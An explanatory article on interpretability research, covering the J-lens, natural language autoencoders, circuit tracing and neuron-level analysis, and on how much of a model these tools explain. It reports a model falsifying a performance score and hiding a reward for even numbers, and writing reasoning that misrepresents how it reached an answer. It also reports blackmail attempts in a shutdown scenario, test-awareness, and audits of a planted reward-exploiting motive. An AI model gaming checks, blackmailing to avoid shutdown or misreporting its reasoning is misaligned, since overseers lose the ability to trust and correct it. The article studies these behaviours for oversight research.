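A natural language autoencoder describes a model's internal state in English sentences, so its output looks much more like a thought than an attribution graph does. Anthropic has used the word "thoughts" in describing both methods. In 2025 it announced that it was tracing Claude's "thoughts" with attribution graphs, and its *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) is subtitled "Turning Claude's thoughts into text". Two months later, Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) presented the J-lens as a way to see "what Claude is thinking but not saying".

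AI researchers also use the term "chain of thought" for the text a model generates while working towards an answer. The model produces this text itself, whereas researchers choose the labels in an attribution graph and a decoding tool supplies the words in a description of activations. All three can be evidence about how a model reached an answer, but they don't always agree.

### How Claude adds, and how it says it adds

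Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59. The model answered that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens, as children learn to do at school. The researchers found no sign of this method in the attribution graph. They had traced two parallel calculations, which the answer did not mention.

Claude could learn to explain addition by imitating people's explanations, while training separately shaped how it adds, so its inaccurate account was not necessarily a lie. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a set of responses that Anthropic invited, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache compare this mismatch to cases in which people give a fictitious account of their own mental processes. One example is choice blindness, in which people justify a choice they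 did not make.

Claude gave this explanation after it had answered, so the explanation could not have helped it to add. A chain of thought, however, comes before the answer, so the model can use it. Nanda points out that a model can perform only a limited number of sequential steps before it produces a token. Writing down intermediate results avoids this limit, so writing real ones helps a model when a problem is hard.

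A model's written steps can misrepresent how it reached its answer. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5 and round down, and told it that someone had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model wrote out its steps and gave the cosine as 0.8. According to the attribution graph, it got 0.8 by working backwards from the suggested answer, since 4 divided by 5 is 0.8. A reader who saw only the written steps would think the model had calculated the cosine.

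Newer models also leave out things that affect their answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, and it always gave one. When they added a formula to its instructions that awarded points for even numbers, the model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the points.

Researchers constructed or selected these cases, so the cases do not show how often written reasoning omits something important. Models sometimes do include important information in their written reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a scenario that tempts it to commit blackmail. In 71% of its attempts, the model wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was a test.

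### Turning activations into sentences

To build a natural language autoencoder, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues start with three copies of a language model. They leave the first unchanged and record its activations at one layer. They train the second, the verbalizer, to turn the activations at a single token into a short text. They train the third, the reconstructor, to turn that text back into the original activations. Training rewards the verbalizer when the reconstruction is close to the original.

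The researchers measure this with a score:

score = 1 − (reconstruction error ÷ error from always guessing the average activations)

If always guessing the average gives an error of 10 and the reconstructor gives an error of 3, the score is 0.7. The autoencoders in the paper scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

The score does not require the text to be readable, and without preparation the verbalizer produced nonsense. The researchers therefore first trained it on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text leading up to each token, and the finished tool kept the style of those summaries. In a blackmail test, one of its descriptions read, "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me." The verbalizer produced this wording from a list of numbers, although the first person makes it sound like an inner monologue. The description is evidence that Claude represented the scenario as artificial,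 but it is not evidence that Claude had formed the sentence.

The descriptions also contain false statements. One quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" from a text that did not include it. Another, about a passage on Korean historical records, named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Broad themes were more reliable than details, and a claim was more likely to be true if it also appeared in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. The researchers found this by comparing the claims with the text, but they have no comparable text for checking claims about the model's reasoning.

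A subtler risk is that the verbalizer and the reconstructor develop a private code. Suppose the verbalizer writes "the user is Danish" whenever a text is about law, and the reconstructor learns what this stands for. The reconstruction would be good even though the description was false. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports that pairs of networks consistently developed such codes in an artificial test where the researchers knew the right answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing descriptions and translating them into French, and found that reconstruction barely suffered. This is good evidence against a code that depends on exact wording, but not against one like "the user is Danish", which keeps its meaning in translation.

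Interventions provide better evidence that a description captures something the model uses. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyme. At the end of that line, before the model wrote the next one, the descriptions mentioned a rabbit. The researchers edited a description to be about a mouse, ran the original and edited versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the results to Claude's activations. About half the time, the model then replaced "rabbit" with another word, most often "mouse" or "house".

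### What the descriptions add to an audit

Anthropic tested natural language autoencoders on the version of Claude that put chocolate in recipes. That was one of dozens of odd habits that came from a single planted motive, which was to exploit supposed flaws in the software that scores the model's answers. AI auditors that used the autoencoders, but had no access to the training data, found the motive 12% to 15% of the time. Without the autoencoders, they found it less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

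The tool made success at least four times as likely, but the auditors still failed in at least 85% of attempts. They also had help that they would not have with an unfamiliar model, because the researchers had trained the autoencoder at a layer where earlier work had located a feature for the planted motive. The output of autoencoders trained at a later layer often mentioned individual habits but not the motive behind them.

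Anthropic also used the tool to estimate how often Claude recognises a test without mentioning it. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, the descriptions indicated awareness of a test for 26% of the problems, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations. The company concluded that Claude suspects it is in a test "more often than it lets on". This wording suggests that Claude is keeping a suspicion to itself. But one description that counted as awareness only noted that the task matched the benchmark's format, which Claude could leave unmentioned without hiding anything.

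### How the J-lens finds words

Training a natural language autoencoder takes a lot of compute, and the verbalizer must generate hundreds of tokens about each token. The J-lens takes much less compute and produces only a list of words.

Gurnee and colleagues start with the model's internal state at one layer and one token, which is a list of numbers. They calculate how a tiny change to each number would alter the model's state at the final layer, at that token and all later ones. The size of the effect divided by the size of the change is a derivative, and the full table of derivatives is called a Jacobian, which gives the lens its name.

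The researchers then average these tables over many positions in 1,000 texts. In a single text, a pattern might lead to the word "spider" only because of an instruction to repeat the last animal. Averaging mostly removes such accidental effects and keeps those that a pattern has across many contexts.

To read a particular state, they multiply it by the averaged table. This gives an estimate of the final state it tends to produce. They then apply the model's own last step, which converts a final state into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and list the tokens with the highest scores:

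word scores = *W* × normalise(*J* × *h*)

Here *h* is the current state, *J* is the averaged table and *W* holds the weights that convert a final state into words. "Normalise" means rescaling the numbers to a standard size.

In a simplified example, the state has one number and the lens scores one word, "spider". Suppose raising the number by 0.01 raises the later score for "spider" by 0.03 in one text and by 0.01 in another. The derivatives are 3 and 1, and their average is 2. If the number is 4, it contributes 4 × 2 = 8 to the lens's score for "spider". A real state contains thousands of numbers, and the lens adds up their contributions to each word's score.

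The list often includes words that appear in neither the question nor the answer. When Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing any steps, 21 topped the list at one layer, 42 at a later one and the answer, 49, near the end. Each word on the list corresponds to a pattern in the model's internal state. The J-space is the set of states that researchers can build from a small number of these patterns, usually no more than 25, and it accounts for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity.

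### A spider becomes an ant

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the words on the list affect the model's reasoning by changing the patterns. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the lens showed "spider" at the middle layers. They measured how strongly the "spider" and "ant" patterns were present and swapped the two amounts, leaving everything else unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

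The researchers repeated this on 50 questions that require an unstated intermediate step. The swap produced the expected new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

The researchers tested whether swapping the animals changed the answer only because the "spider" pattern contained a little of the "8" pattern. If so, swapping the answers directly should have worked at the same depth as swapping the animals. They tried the direct swap at different layers and found that the animal swap took effect earlier, by about 17% of the model's depth. The model apparently used the animal before it had computed the number of legs.

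In another test, the researchers replaced "France" with "China" while the model answered questions about France. The model gave China's capital, language and continent instead. The same edit worked for each question, which suggests that different parts of the model use a shared representation of the country.

Anthropic's public post describes this example but gives no success rate. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap worked in 76 of 192 trials, or about 40%. At double strength, it worked in 101, or 53%. It worked most reliably for countries and badly for numbers. Failures were concentrated in trials where the original word appeared only weakly in the lens, so the model may have represented those concepts in a form the lens does not capture.

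One swap changed only some of the model's behaviour. The researchers showed the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its J-space. The model then said that the passage was in French, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as an author who wrote in the language. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The information that the text was Spanish must also have been available outside the part they had changed.

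### Taking the J-space away

If the model uses these patterns for reasoning, removing them should damage reasoning more than other abilities. To test this, the researchers removed the ten most active word patterns at every token, across a range of layers. They kept the pattern for any word the model was about to say, because removing it would have prevented the model from giving its answer.

The model still wrote fluently, judged whether a text was positive or negative, and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before. But its accuracy fell almost to zero on questions with an unstated intermediate step, and its summaries and sonnets became worse than those of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Its performance on arithmetic word problems fell much less when it could write out its steps than when it had to answer immediately. This is evidence that a chain of thought can replace some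 of the model's internal reasoning, even if the text is not a full account of how it reached the answer.

The claim in Anthropic's post that Claude "lost its higher-order cognitive functions" is too broad. The affected tasks included translation and recalling trivia, but the model could still pick the odd one out from a list. Gurnee and colleagues concede that they cannot predict which tasks need the J-space.

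### Words in an audit

The researchers also applied the J-lens to the blackmail test, in which Claude acts as an email assistant and learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. As Sonnet 4.5 read the emails, the lens showed "leverage", "threat" and "survival", but also "fake" and "fictional". The model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs.

When the researchers removed the patterns for "fake", "fictional" and similar words, the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, or 7%. It wrote that the scenario was a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%. In the large majority of runs it still refused and gave ethical reasons.

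Anthropic took this as a sign that the model had behaved well partly because it had detected that it was being tested. Nanda suggested a less interesting explanation: removing the pattern for "fake" may simply make the model less likely to write the word, and a model that has not written "this is a test" will continue differently. He still expected some real effect, but considered the result weaker evidence than the swaps that changed a single answer.

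Gurnee and colleagues also applied the lens to another model with the chocolate habit and its hidden motive. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among the top words even on unrelated questions, such as a multiplication problem. Neither word appeared in an ordinary version of the model. The logit lens, an older method that skips the averaged derivatives, showed neither word in the altered model.

In a pre-release test, Claude Opus 4.6 was supposed to improve a system's performance but instead edited the file that held the score. While it wrote the false numbers, the lens showed "manipulation". The word is suggestive, but an auditor could already see that the model had falsified the score.

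### What "thinking but not saying" adds

In plainer terms, the model in the spider experiment computed an internal variable that affected its later output. The same is true of a pocket calculator that computes 21 on the way to 49. "Thinking" adds that the variable represents something, such as a spider, and that the model can use it for different purposes. The swaps are fairly good evidence for both claims. Nanda calls the place where a model keeps such variables its "working memory", which conveys both claims without suggesting that the model is hiding anything.

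"But not saying" implies that the model could have said "spider" and chose not to, since listeners usually assume this about people who think something and don't say it. The experiments did not test that implication. Nobody had asked the model to name the animal, and "spider" was an intermediate step in answering a question about legs.

Readers may also take "reading thoughts" to mean that researchers have a complete record. The J-lens is limited to single tokens, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words and other concepts may not appear at all. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) proposes a method for scoring longer phrases. Gurnee and colleagues also found some lists they could not interpret.

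A better decoder would still miss whatever the model does outside the J-space. When Claude continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke them in about the right place, which requires keeping track of their length. But numbers appeared in the J-lens only when the researchers asked how long the lines were. A harmful habit could become automatic in the same way, and the lens could miss it too. Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that the J-lens is sufficient for monitoring.

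The lens can also raise false alarms, and Nanda expects many. Telling the model to ignore a concept made that concept more likely to appear in the lens than not mentioning it did, much as people told not to think of a white bear tend to think of one. So if "blackmail" appears in the lens, the model could be considering blackmail, or it could only have recognised an opportunity for blackmail in the emails.

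The same ambiguity makes it hard to infer intentions. Anthropic writes in its post that the J-lens "reveals its intentions" when "manipulation" appears as the model falsifies a score. The research paper more cautiously notes that a list of words does not show how the concepts fit together. On its own, "manipulation" could belong to a plan to manipulate someone, a description of what the model is doing or an objection to it. If the model stopped falsifying scores when researchers removed the "manipulation" pattern, they would have better evidence that the pattern was part of a plan.

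The phrase "what Claude is thinking" also implies a single thinker. After the Spanish swap, the model named one language and wrote in another, which is hard to describe as one thinker with one belief. The J-space also exists before developers train a model to act as the Assistant. Gurnee and colleagues tested the model before and after this training with a message from a user who had taken a dangerous dose of painkillers and felt better. Before Assistant training, the lens showed words about the user's state, such as "pain" and "feels". After it, the lens showed "dangerous" and "WARNING" at the same point. Training had made the J-space reflect the Assistant's response more strongly, which gives some basis for linking these words to Claude in particular.

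Finally, readers may conclude that a system with thoughts has experiences. When the researchers removed part of the J-space, Claude described its own experience in flatter, more mechanical language. Its description of a person opening a letter from a long-lost friend also became flatter. The removed patterns seem to help Claude write about experience in general, which does not show that it has any. Anthropic says its experiments do not show that Claude can feel things.

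### The dispute over the workspace

Anthropic's title refers to global workspace theory, which holds that the brain contains many specialised systems working separately and without awareness. According to the theory, information becomes conscious when it enters a workspace that all these systems share. Philosophers call information access-conscious if someone can report it, reason with it and use it to guide action. Phenomenal consciousness is having experiences at all. Anthropic argues that the J-space supports the functions of access consciousness, and leaves open whether Claude has experiences.

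Nanda assessed the four claims in this argument separately. He was persuaded by the scientific claim that models store intermediate results in some kind of working memory, and he accepted that the J-lens is a better way to find them than the logit lens. He was "somewhat persuaded" of its practical value for auditors. He expressed no strong opinion on the philosophical claim that this memory is like a global workspace, and called that claim the least interesting of the four.

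His team tried to reproduce the results on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The team succeeded on tests of multilingual words and misspellings, and partly succeeded in getting the model to hold a concept in mind on request. It failed on poetry and arithmetic, perhaps because it made mistakes or because Qwen is weaker. On questions like the one about the spider, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate step, possibly because the questions were too easy. Nanda concluded that the core claims held, but he was not convinced that all the details apply to other models.

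Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the workspace theory, were more enthusiastic. They called the discovery a landmark and described decoding the J-space as "mind reading" (their quotation marks). They hold that being conscious of information just means having it in a global workspace, so they see no reason in principle why a machine could not be conscious.

They also listed ways Claude differs from people. The brain keeps a thought active by sending signals around in loops, whereas a language model passes signals through its layers in one direction. The model can, however, feed its written output back in. Claude has no body that could produce pleasure or pain, and a conversation leaves no lasting memory in its weights. Dehaene and Naccache therefore doubt that it has any sense of being the same self over time.

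In the same collection, Butlin and colleagues, who study whether AI systems could be conscious or deserve moral consideration, called the results the most significant evidence of consciousness that interpretability researchers had found in language models. They remained "very uncertain" about phenomenal consciousness and doubted parts of the case for a workspace.

In *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research*, published in his newsletter The Intrinsic Perspective, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel rejected the argument. The J-lens finds patterns that make a model more likely to say certain words, so it measures how reportable something is. Scientists also rely on people's reports to decide what those people are conscious of. Under a theory that consciousness is simply reportable information, the predictions and the evidence for them come from the same source,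 so no experiment could show that the theory is wrong.

Hoel's argument is strong against treating the J-space as a measure of consciousness, but less effective against the claim about reasoning, which could have turned out to be false. Gurnee and colleagues tested that claim by finding patterns for intermediate steps without the J-lens, then splitting each pattern into a part that the lens could express in words and a larger remainder. Swapping the expressible part changed the model's answer as expected in 61% of 90 questions, compared with 28% for the remainder. When they also stopped the remainder from influencing the J-space, the 28% fell to 6%. Hoel allows that reportable information may be useful for multi-step reasoning.

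He also questioned whether other models have the structure that Anthropic found in Sonnet 4.5, where a distinct band of middle layers seems to act as the workspace. Another researcher's early analysis of open models did not show such clear bands, and Nanda's team found them less clean in Qwen. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the change is more gradual in some models and call their choice of where the workspace ends "somewhat post-hoc".

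Will Douglas Heaven, who covered the J-space for MIT Technology Review, was uneasy about describing language models in brain-like terms. Anthropic replied that the analogy had led to predictions that proved true. One was that changing what a model would say about its behaviour if asked should also change the behaviour. The researchers trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to give principled answers when interrupted during a task and asked to reflect. When they tested it without interrupting, its average dishonesty score for reporting on fabricated software bugs, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. The score rose to 0.22 when they removed the patterns for words such as "ethical" and "honestly".

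This is an impressive result, but Nanda thought that other theories could have suggested the same experiment. Dehaene and Naccache proposed a more specific test. They argue that information enters the brain's workspace all at once or not at all. After Dehaene and Naccache had written their first draft, Anthropic's researchers gave Claude artificial blends of two country names. The early layers reflected the proportions of the blend, but a little over a third of the way through the model, its internal state switched sharply to one country or the other.

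Global workspace theory had predicted this result before the researchers looked for it. Hoel replies that any model has to settle on an interpretation of an ambiguous input at some point. Nanda's "working memory" description also explains the spider and France swaps without reference to consciousness. To support the comparison with a global workspace in particular, researchers need the theory to correctly predict results that contradict these plainer descriptions.

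## How much of a model has been explained

Developers have published several figures for how much their interpretability tools capture, but none of them measures what percentage of a model researchers understand. To calculate that percentage, researchers would have to agree on what to count, how many of those things a model contains, and when to consider one explained.

It is similarly difficult to measure how much French a student knows. Someone who knows 2,000 words might recognise four out of five words in a newspaper article, know a few per cent of the words in a large dictionary and be unable to follow a film. Each is a reasonable measure of some part of the student's French, but none gives the percentage of French that the student knows.

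Anthropic's best-known figures count very different things:

| Figure | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Over 30 million features, where a billion or more may exist | Amodei, April 2025 | Patterns found in Claude 3 Sonnet, against a guess at the total |
| About a quarter of prompts | Lindsey and colleagues, March 2025 | Prompts for which researchers found the attribution graph of Claude 3.5 Haiku satisfying |
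| A few hours | Anthropic, March 2025 | Human work needed to understand the circuits for a prompt of tens of words |
| Less than a tenth | Anthropic, July 2026 | The J-space's share of the activity inside Claude |

The figures have different units and do not all describe the same model, so they cannot be added or compared. For example, the figures of a quarter in 2025 and a tenth in 2026 do not mean that Anthropic understood less of Claude than before.

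### Counting features

Amodei wrote that Anthropic had found 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet and that a billion or more "may" exist, which means it had found about 3% at most. But researchers set the maximum number of features before they train an autoencoder, so the 30 million partly reflects the size of the autoencoder they chose. The billion is an estimate, and nobody has counted the total.

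The total could also change with the tool. Larger transcoders divide concepts more finely, so one feature for San Francisco might become ten features for its neighbourhoods. The count would go up, but researchers might be no better at explaining how the model answers a question about the city. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku also has 30 million features, but the two counts shouldn't be added together because they come from different models.

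Amodei wrote that even if researchers knew every concept and circuit in a model, there would still be "a gap from abstract theory to practical value".

### Variance explained

Researchers can measure how closely the features they have found reproduce the original activations, which avoids guessing how many features exist. The usual measure is variance explained, which is 1 minus the reconstruction error divided by the error from always guessing the average. The score for natural language autoencoders has the same form. Ameisen and colleagues report an error of 21.7% for the largest transcoder trained on Claude 3.5 Haiku, so its features explained about 78% of the variance in the output of the model's neurons.

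"Explained" here means only, in the statistical sense, that the copied numbers are close to the originals. This can be true even if nobody has understood a single feature. Even an untrained network can yield features that look interpretable.

The measure also gives large fluctuations more weight than small ones, whatever the model uses them for. Suppose a layer represents how long a text is and whether the user's request is dangerous, and length accounts for 99% of the variance. A copy that preserved only the length would explain 99% of the variance but be useless to a safety auditor.

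The J-space is a small part of Claude's activity, but Claude's multi-step reasoning almost disappeared without it. Anthropic suggests this may be because, in some parts of the network, about a hundred times as many components read from or write to J-space patterns as to ordinary ones. The "tenth" is therefore a poor guide to how much of Claude's reasoning the J-lens can reveal. The share could be much more than a tenth for some tasks and almost nothing for others.

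### Loss recovered

Researchers can test whether the part a copy misses affects the model's predictions by running the model with the copy in place of the original activations and measuring how much worse it predicts text. The standard measure is the loss, which is lower when the model predicts better. It is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next.

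loss recovered = (loss with the layer removed − loss with the reconstruction) ÷ (loss with the layer removed − original loss)

Take an invented model with a loss of 2.0. Its loss rises to 8.0 when researchers remove a layer, and is 2.3 when they replace the layer with a reconstruction. The reconstruction recovers

(8.0 − 2.3) ÷ (8.0 − 2.0) = 5.7 ÷ 6.0 = 95%

Recovering 95% sounds nearly complete because the formula compares the reconstruction with a wrecked model. At the wrecked model's loss of 8.0, the correct token typically gets a probability of about 0.03%. A reconstruction could recover most of the difference by preserving common words and basic grammar. The typical probability is 10% at the reconstruction's loss of 2.3 and about 14% at the original model's loss of 2.0. That improvement from 2.3 to 2.0 may include much of what makes a good model better than a mediocre one, and developers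 pay a lot for it. If it takes ten times as much training compute, a reconstruction that recovers 95% loses the benefit of nine-tenths of the compute.

OpenAI reported a gap of this size in 2024, after training a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4. When the researchers passed GPT-4's activations through the autoencoder, the model performed about as well as one trained with a tenth of the compute. GPT-4 is now out of date, but a high percentage of recovered loss can still hide a gap like this.

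The percentage also depends on how researchers remove the layer. They might set its output to zero, or to its average value, which usually raises the loss less. If using the average raised the loss only to 5.0, the same reconstruction would recover 2.7 out of 3.0, or 90%, even though the model's predictions with it would be just as good. Readers can avoid being misled if researchers publish the three losses as well as the percentage.

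Replacing one layer at a time can also make a tool look better than it is. Ameisen and colleagues replaced the neurons in every layer at once, and they warn that errors can compound from one layer to the next.

### One transcoder, four scores

Ameisen and colleagues write that the quality of their explanations is difficult to reduce to one number. They ask separately whether people can interpret the features, whether the graph is enough to account for the model's behaviour, and whether the model really uses the mechanisms in the graph.

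How much of a model has been explained depends heavily on the measure. In "Circuit Tracing", the largest transcoder for the small 18-layer model explained about 88% of the variance, but the replacement model built from it predicted the same next token as the original only about half the time.

The researchers also scored individual attribution graphs by how much they relied on error terms, which account for the difference between the features and the original model. In one example, features and prompt tokens supplied 80% of the input to the nodes that mattered most, but only 61% of the influence travelled from the prompt to the output without passing through an error term. The second score is stricter because a single error term excludes a whole path. If features supplied 90% of the input at each step of a five-step path, only 0.9⁵, or about 59%, of the influence would bypass the error terms.

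Making a graph readable lowers its score further. For a prompt about an acronym, Ameisen and colleagues pruned the same graph to different sizes:

| Nodes kept | Share of important inputs accounted for |
|---|---|
| 236 | 87% |
| 137 | 83% |
| 55 | 70% |
| 27 | 58% |

The diagrams most readers see are simpler still, because researchers group the nodes and show only the parts they find most interesting. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately did not score these diagrams. The diagrams often leave out parts that are "boring" but necessary, such as features that recognise a maths problem. So nobody has measured how much of Claude's answer is explained by the diagram that leads from Dallas through Texas to Austin.

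### Usable circuits and hours of work

The share of prompts with a usable circuit is easier to understand than the other measures, but it depends on the researchers' judgement and their choice of prompts. Lindsey and colleagues put it at about a quarter of the prompts they had tried, but say it is difficult to quantify precisely. Those prompts may be quite unlike what people usually ask Claude. They describe their published cases as "existence proofs", evidence that a mechanism operates in certain contexts, and as "undoubtedly a biased sample".

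Lindsey and colleagues say that even in their successful cases, their discoveries capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Success on a quarter of the prompts therefore doesn't mean that they explained a quarter of Claude 3.5 Haiku, or even everything the model did on those prompts.

When the researchers find nothing, the tool may have missed something or there may have been nothing to find. In about half the poems they investigated, they found features for a rhyming word before the model had begun the line. In the others, the transcoder may have lacked the right features, or the model may not have planned ahead, in which case even a perfect tool would have found no planning.

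Anthropic told the public in March 2025 that, even on short, simple prompts, the method "only captures a fraction of the total computation performed by Claude". It added that people needed a few hours to understand the circuits for prompts of tens of words, while modern models reason over thousands. If three hours were enough for 30 words and the work grew in proportion, 3,000 words would take 300 hours.

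The estimate of hours applies to circuit tracing in early 2025. The J-lens and natural language autoencoders produce words that an auditor can read without first tracing a circuit, but they don't show how one step leads to the next.

### The return to neurons

Most of these figures come from tools that researchers built because single neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts. In 2026 several groups argued that researchers had given up on neurons too soon.

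*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., January 2026) reported that neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder features, meaning that researchers do not need an autoencoder to describe a model's computation with relatively few active parts. Ameisen and colleagues (2025) had found that transcoders did substantially better than neurons on all their measures, so the answer may depend on the tools and the test. Neurons have the advantage of being part of the original model, so researchers who trace circuits through them don't have to worry that a replacement works differently.

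Nick Cammarata, who helped write *Zoom In* in 2020 and now works at Goodfire, went further in October with *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. It estimates that in the open model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. A neuron in such a model can activate strongly in a positive or negative direction, and Cammarata counts these as separate poles, so a neuron with one main job at each pole could have two jobs in all. If the poles were independent, both would have a single main job in about 81% of neurons.

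Earlier estimates were far lower. In 2023, a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI rated about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The same year, Anthropic researchers scored the interpretability of neurons in a small one-layer model from 0 to 14, and the median score was 0. Cammarata attributes the increase to better tools and modern models. Because the models, tools and definitions differ, the rise from 1.7% to 90% does not measure how much more researchers have learned.

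Cammarata argues that many apparently unrelated functions of a neuron developed from one another during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last would think that the neuron detected two unrelated things.

The essay calls itself a working hypothesis and warns readers not to hold the percentage "too tightly". The percentage depends partly on whether researchers count weak activations. For example, a neuron that responds strongly to the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata's software also misinterpreted this neuron because it looked only at the preceding text. It reported unrelated jobs where the neuron was often predicting the word "boat". Cammarata didn't consider a single score very important, but early reviewers had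 "felt unanchored" without one.

The Chinese technology site 雷峰网 (Leiphone) announced in a headline that 99% of neurons were clearly visible and that AI was not a black box. The 99–100% figure in Cammarata's essay refers to neurons in the last layer of an image model that Cammarata had retrained with an improved design.

### What counts as one job

Researchers call a neuron or feature "monosemantic" if it has a single meaning, but they use several tests for this, and the same neuron or feature can pass one and fail another. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* lists five tests, including whether the neuron or feature responds to a coherent set of inputs, whether a short description fits its behaviour and whether it plays a single causal role.

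A neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, shows how this can happen. It activates on texts about both computer security and the Bible, but its effect on the output is simple. It helps the model produce "John", whether for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, or for the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of the texts that activate the neuron did not mention "John".

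The example comes from *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which Anthropic published in November. Shone and Dunlap looked at both what activates neurons and what they contribute to the output, and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This supports Cammarata's general view but does not raise the 90% figure to 99%, because Shone and Dunlap counted cases and Cammarata counted neuron poles.

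Researchers can make such claims less dependent on opinion by testing whether a description predicts what a neuron will do. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents experiment on the neurons of another open Qwen model and describe them in English. Given only a neuron's description, a second AI model could tell passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. This is a fairly easy test, because the description "Colorado" would be enough to separate most passages about Colorado from random text, but it might not show whether the neuron also responds to Utah.

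In a harder test, the AI model used the description to estimate the neuron's activation at each token where the neuron was strongly active. These estimates undid 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron. The calculation resembles loss recovered, but it is better evidence of understanding because the information had to pass through a description that people can read. An autoencoder can score well on loss recovered with features that nobody can interpret.

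### From neurons to behaviour

Tigges and colleagues also found that the model depends mainly on its strongest activations. This mixture-of-experts model sends each token to only a few groups of neurons, called experts. When the researchers silenced the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts, the loss rose by only 2.9%.

This percentage has a different denominator from loss recovered. In the invented example, the loss rises 15%, from 2.0 to 2.3, while loss recovered is 95%. A 2.9% rise from 2.0 would take the loss to about 2.06, and loss recovered would be 99%.

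At the end of November, a group writing under a pseudonym replied with *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), which allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons 23 open models needed on each token. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even with a perfect label for every neuron, a researcher would still have to work out how about 286,000 of them combined to produce one token.

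The group also found that the original result depended on which neurons Tigges and colleagues had included. They had left untouched an additional expert in their model that processes every token, and counting its neurons raised the share kept under their rule from about 8% to about 18%. inneratom-ai had not yet tested Cammarata's claim that 90% of neuron poles have one main job, but planned to next.

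Explaining a model may be feasible despite its many neurons, because many of them may represent related concepts. Shone and Dunlap found that researchers usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but that these neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. For example, a model's knowledge of a city would be spread across many neurons, most of them with sensible labels.

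Even so, labelling the parts of a model does not explain how they work together, just as a list of what each transistor does would not explain how the Atari chip runs Donkey Kong. If Cammarata's estimate is right, researchers could study the original neurons without first translating them, but they would still have to explain complex behaviour in terms of those neurons.

Another reply concerns the texts on which researchers test their explanations. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praises Goodfire's work but notes that researchers took up mechanistic interpretability partly to anticipate harmful behaviour that nobody had seen before. A description that fits a neuron on ordinary text may fail on an unusual prompt, where such behaviour might appear. The writer also regrets that outsiders cannot tell whether the techniques apply to commercial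 models whose designs are secret.

Predicting a model's new behaviour is the measure closest to what most people mean by understanding the model. But nobody has a list of everything a model might do, so every success rate depends on which behaviours researchers test. For example, the word swaps in the J-space produced the expected answer much more often on one set of questions than on another.

Researchers can also test partial knowledge of a model by using it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained for the purpose. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had received extra training. Shone and Dunlap also examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity.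 Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge without removing it, and the neurons helped show how.

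## The black box, closed and opened, in policy arguments

Engineers call a system a black box if they can see its inputs and outputs but not how it turns one into the other. People who want stricter rules for AI often use the phrase to explain their concerns. In November 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told President Joe Biden that recent advances had solved this problem, and later repeated the claim to a committee of the UK Parliament. Interpretability researchers replied that it was false.

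The phrase "black box" brings different objects to mind for different people. Scientific American's *Why We Need to See Inside AI's Black Box* notes that some people think of the recorder in an aeroplane, which is useful after a crash. For them, a black box is something experts open to find out exactly what went wrong.

### Three kinds of opacity

In a 2016 paper, *How the Machine 'Thinks'*, the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three reasons why people cannot see how an algorithm reached a decision. A company may keep its system secret. People outside the field may lack the technical training to understand it. Or the system may be too complex for anyone to follow, even the engineers who built it.

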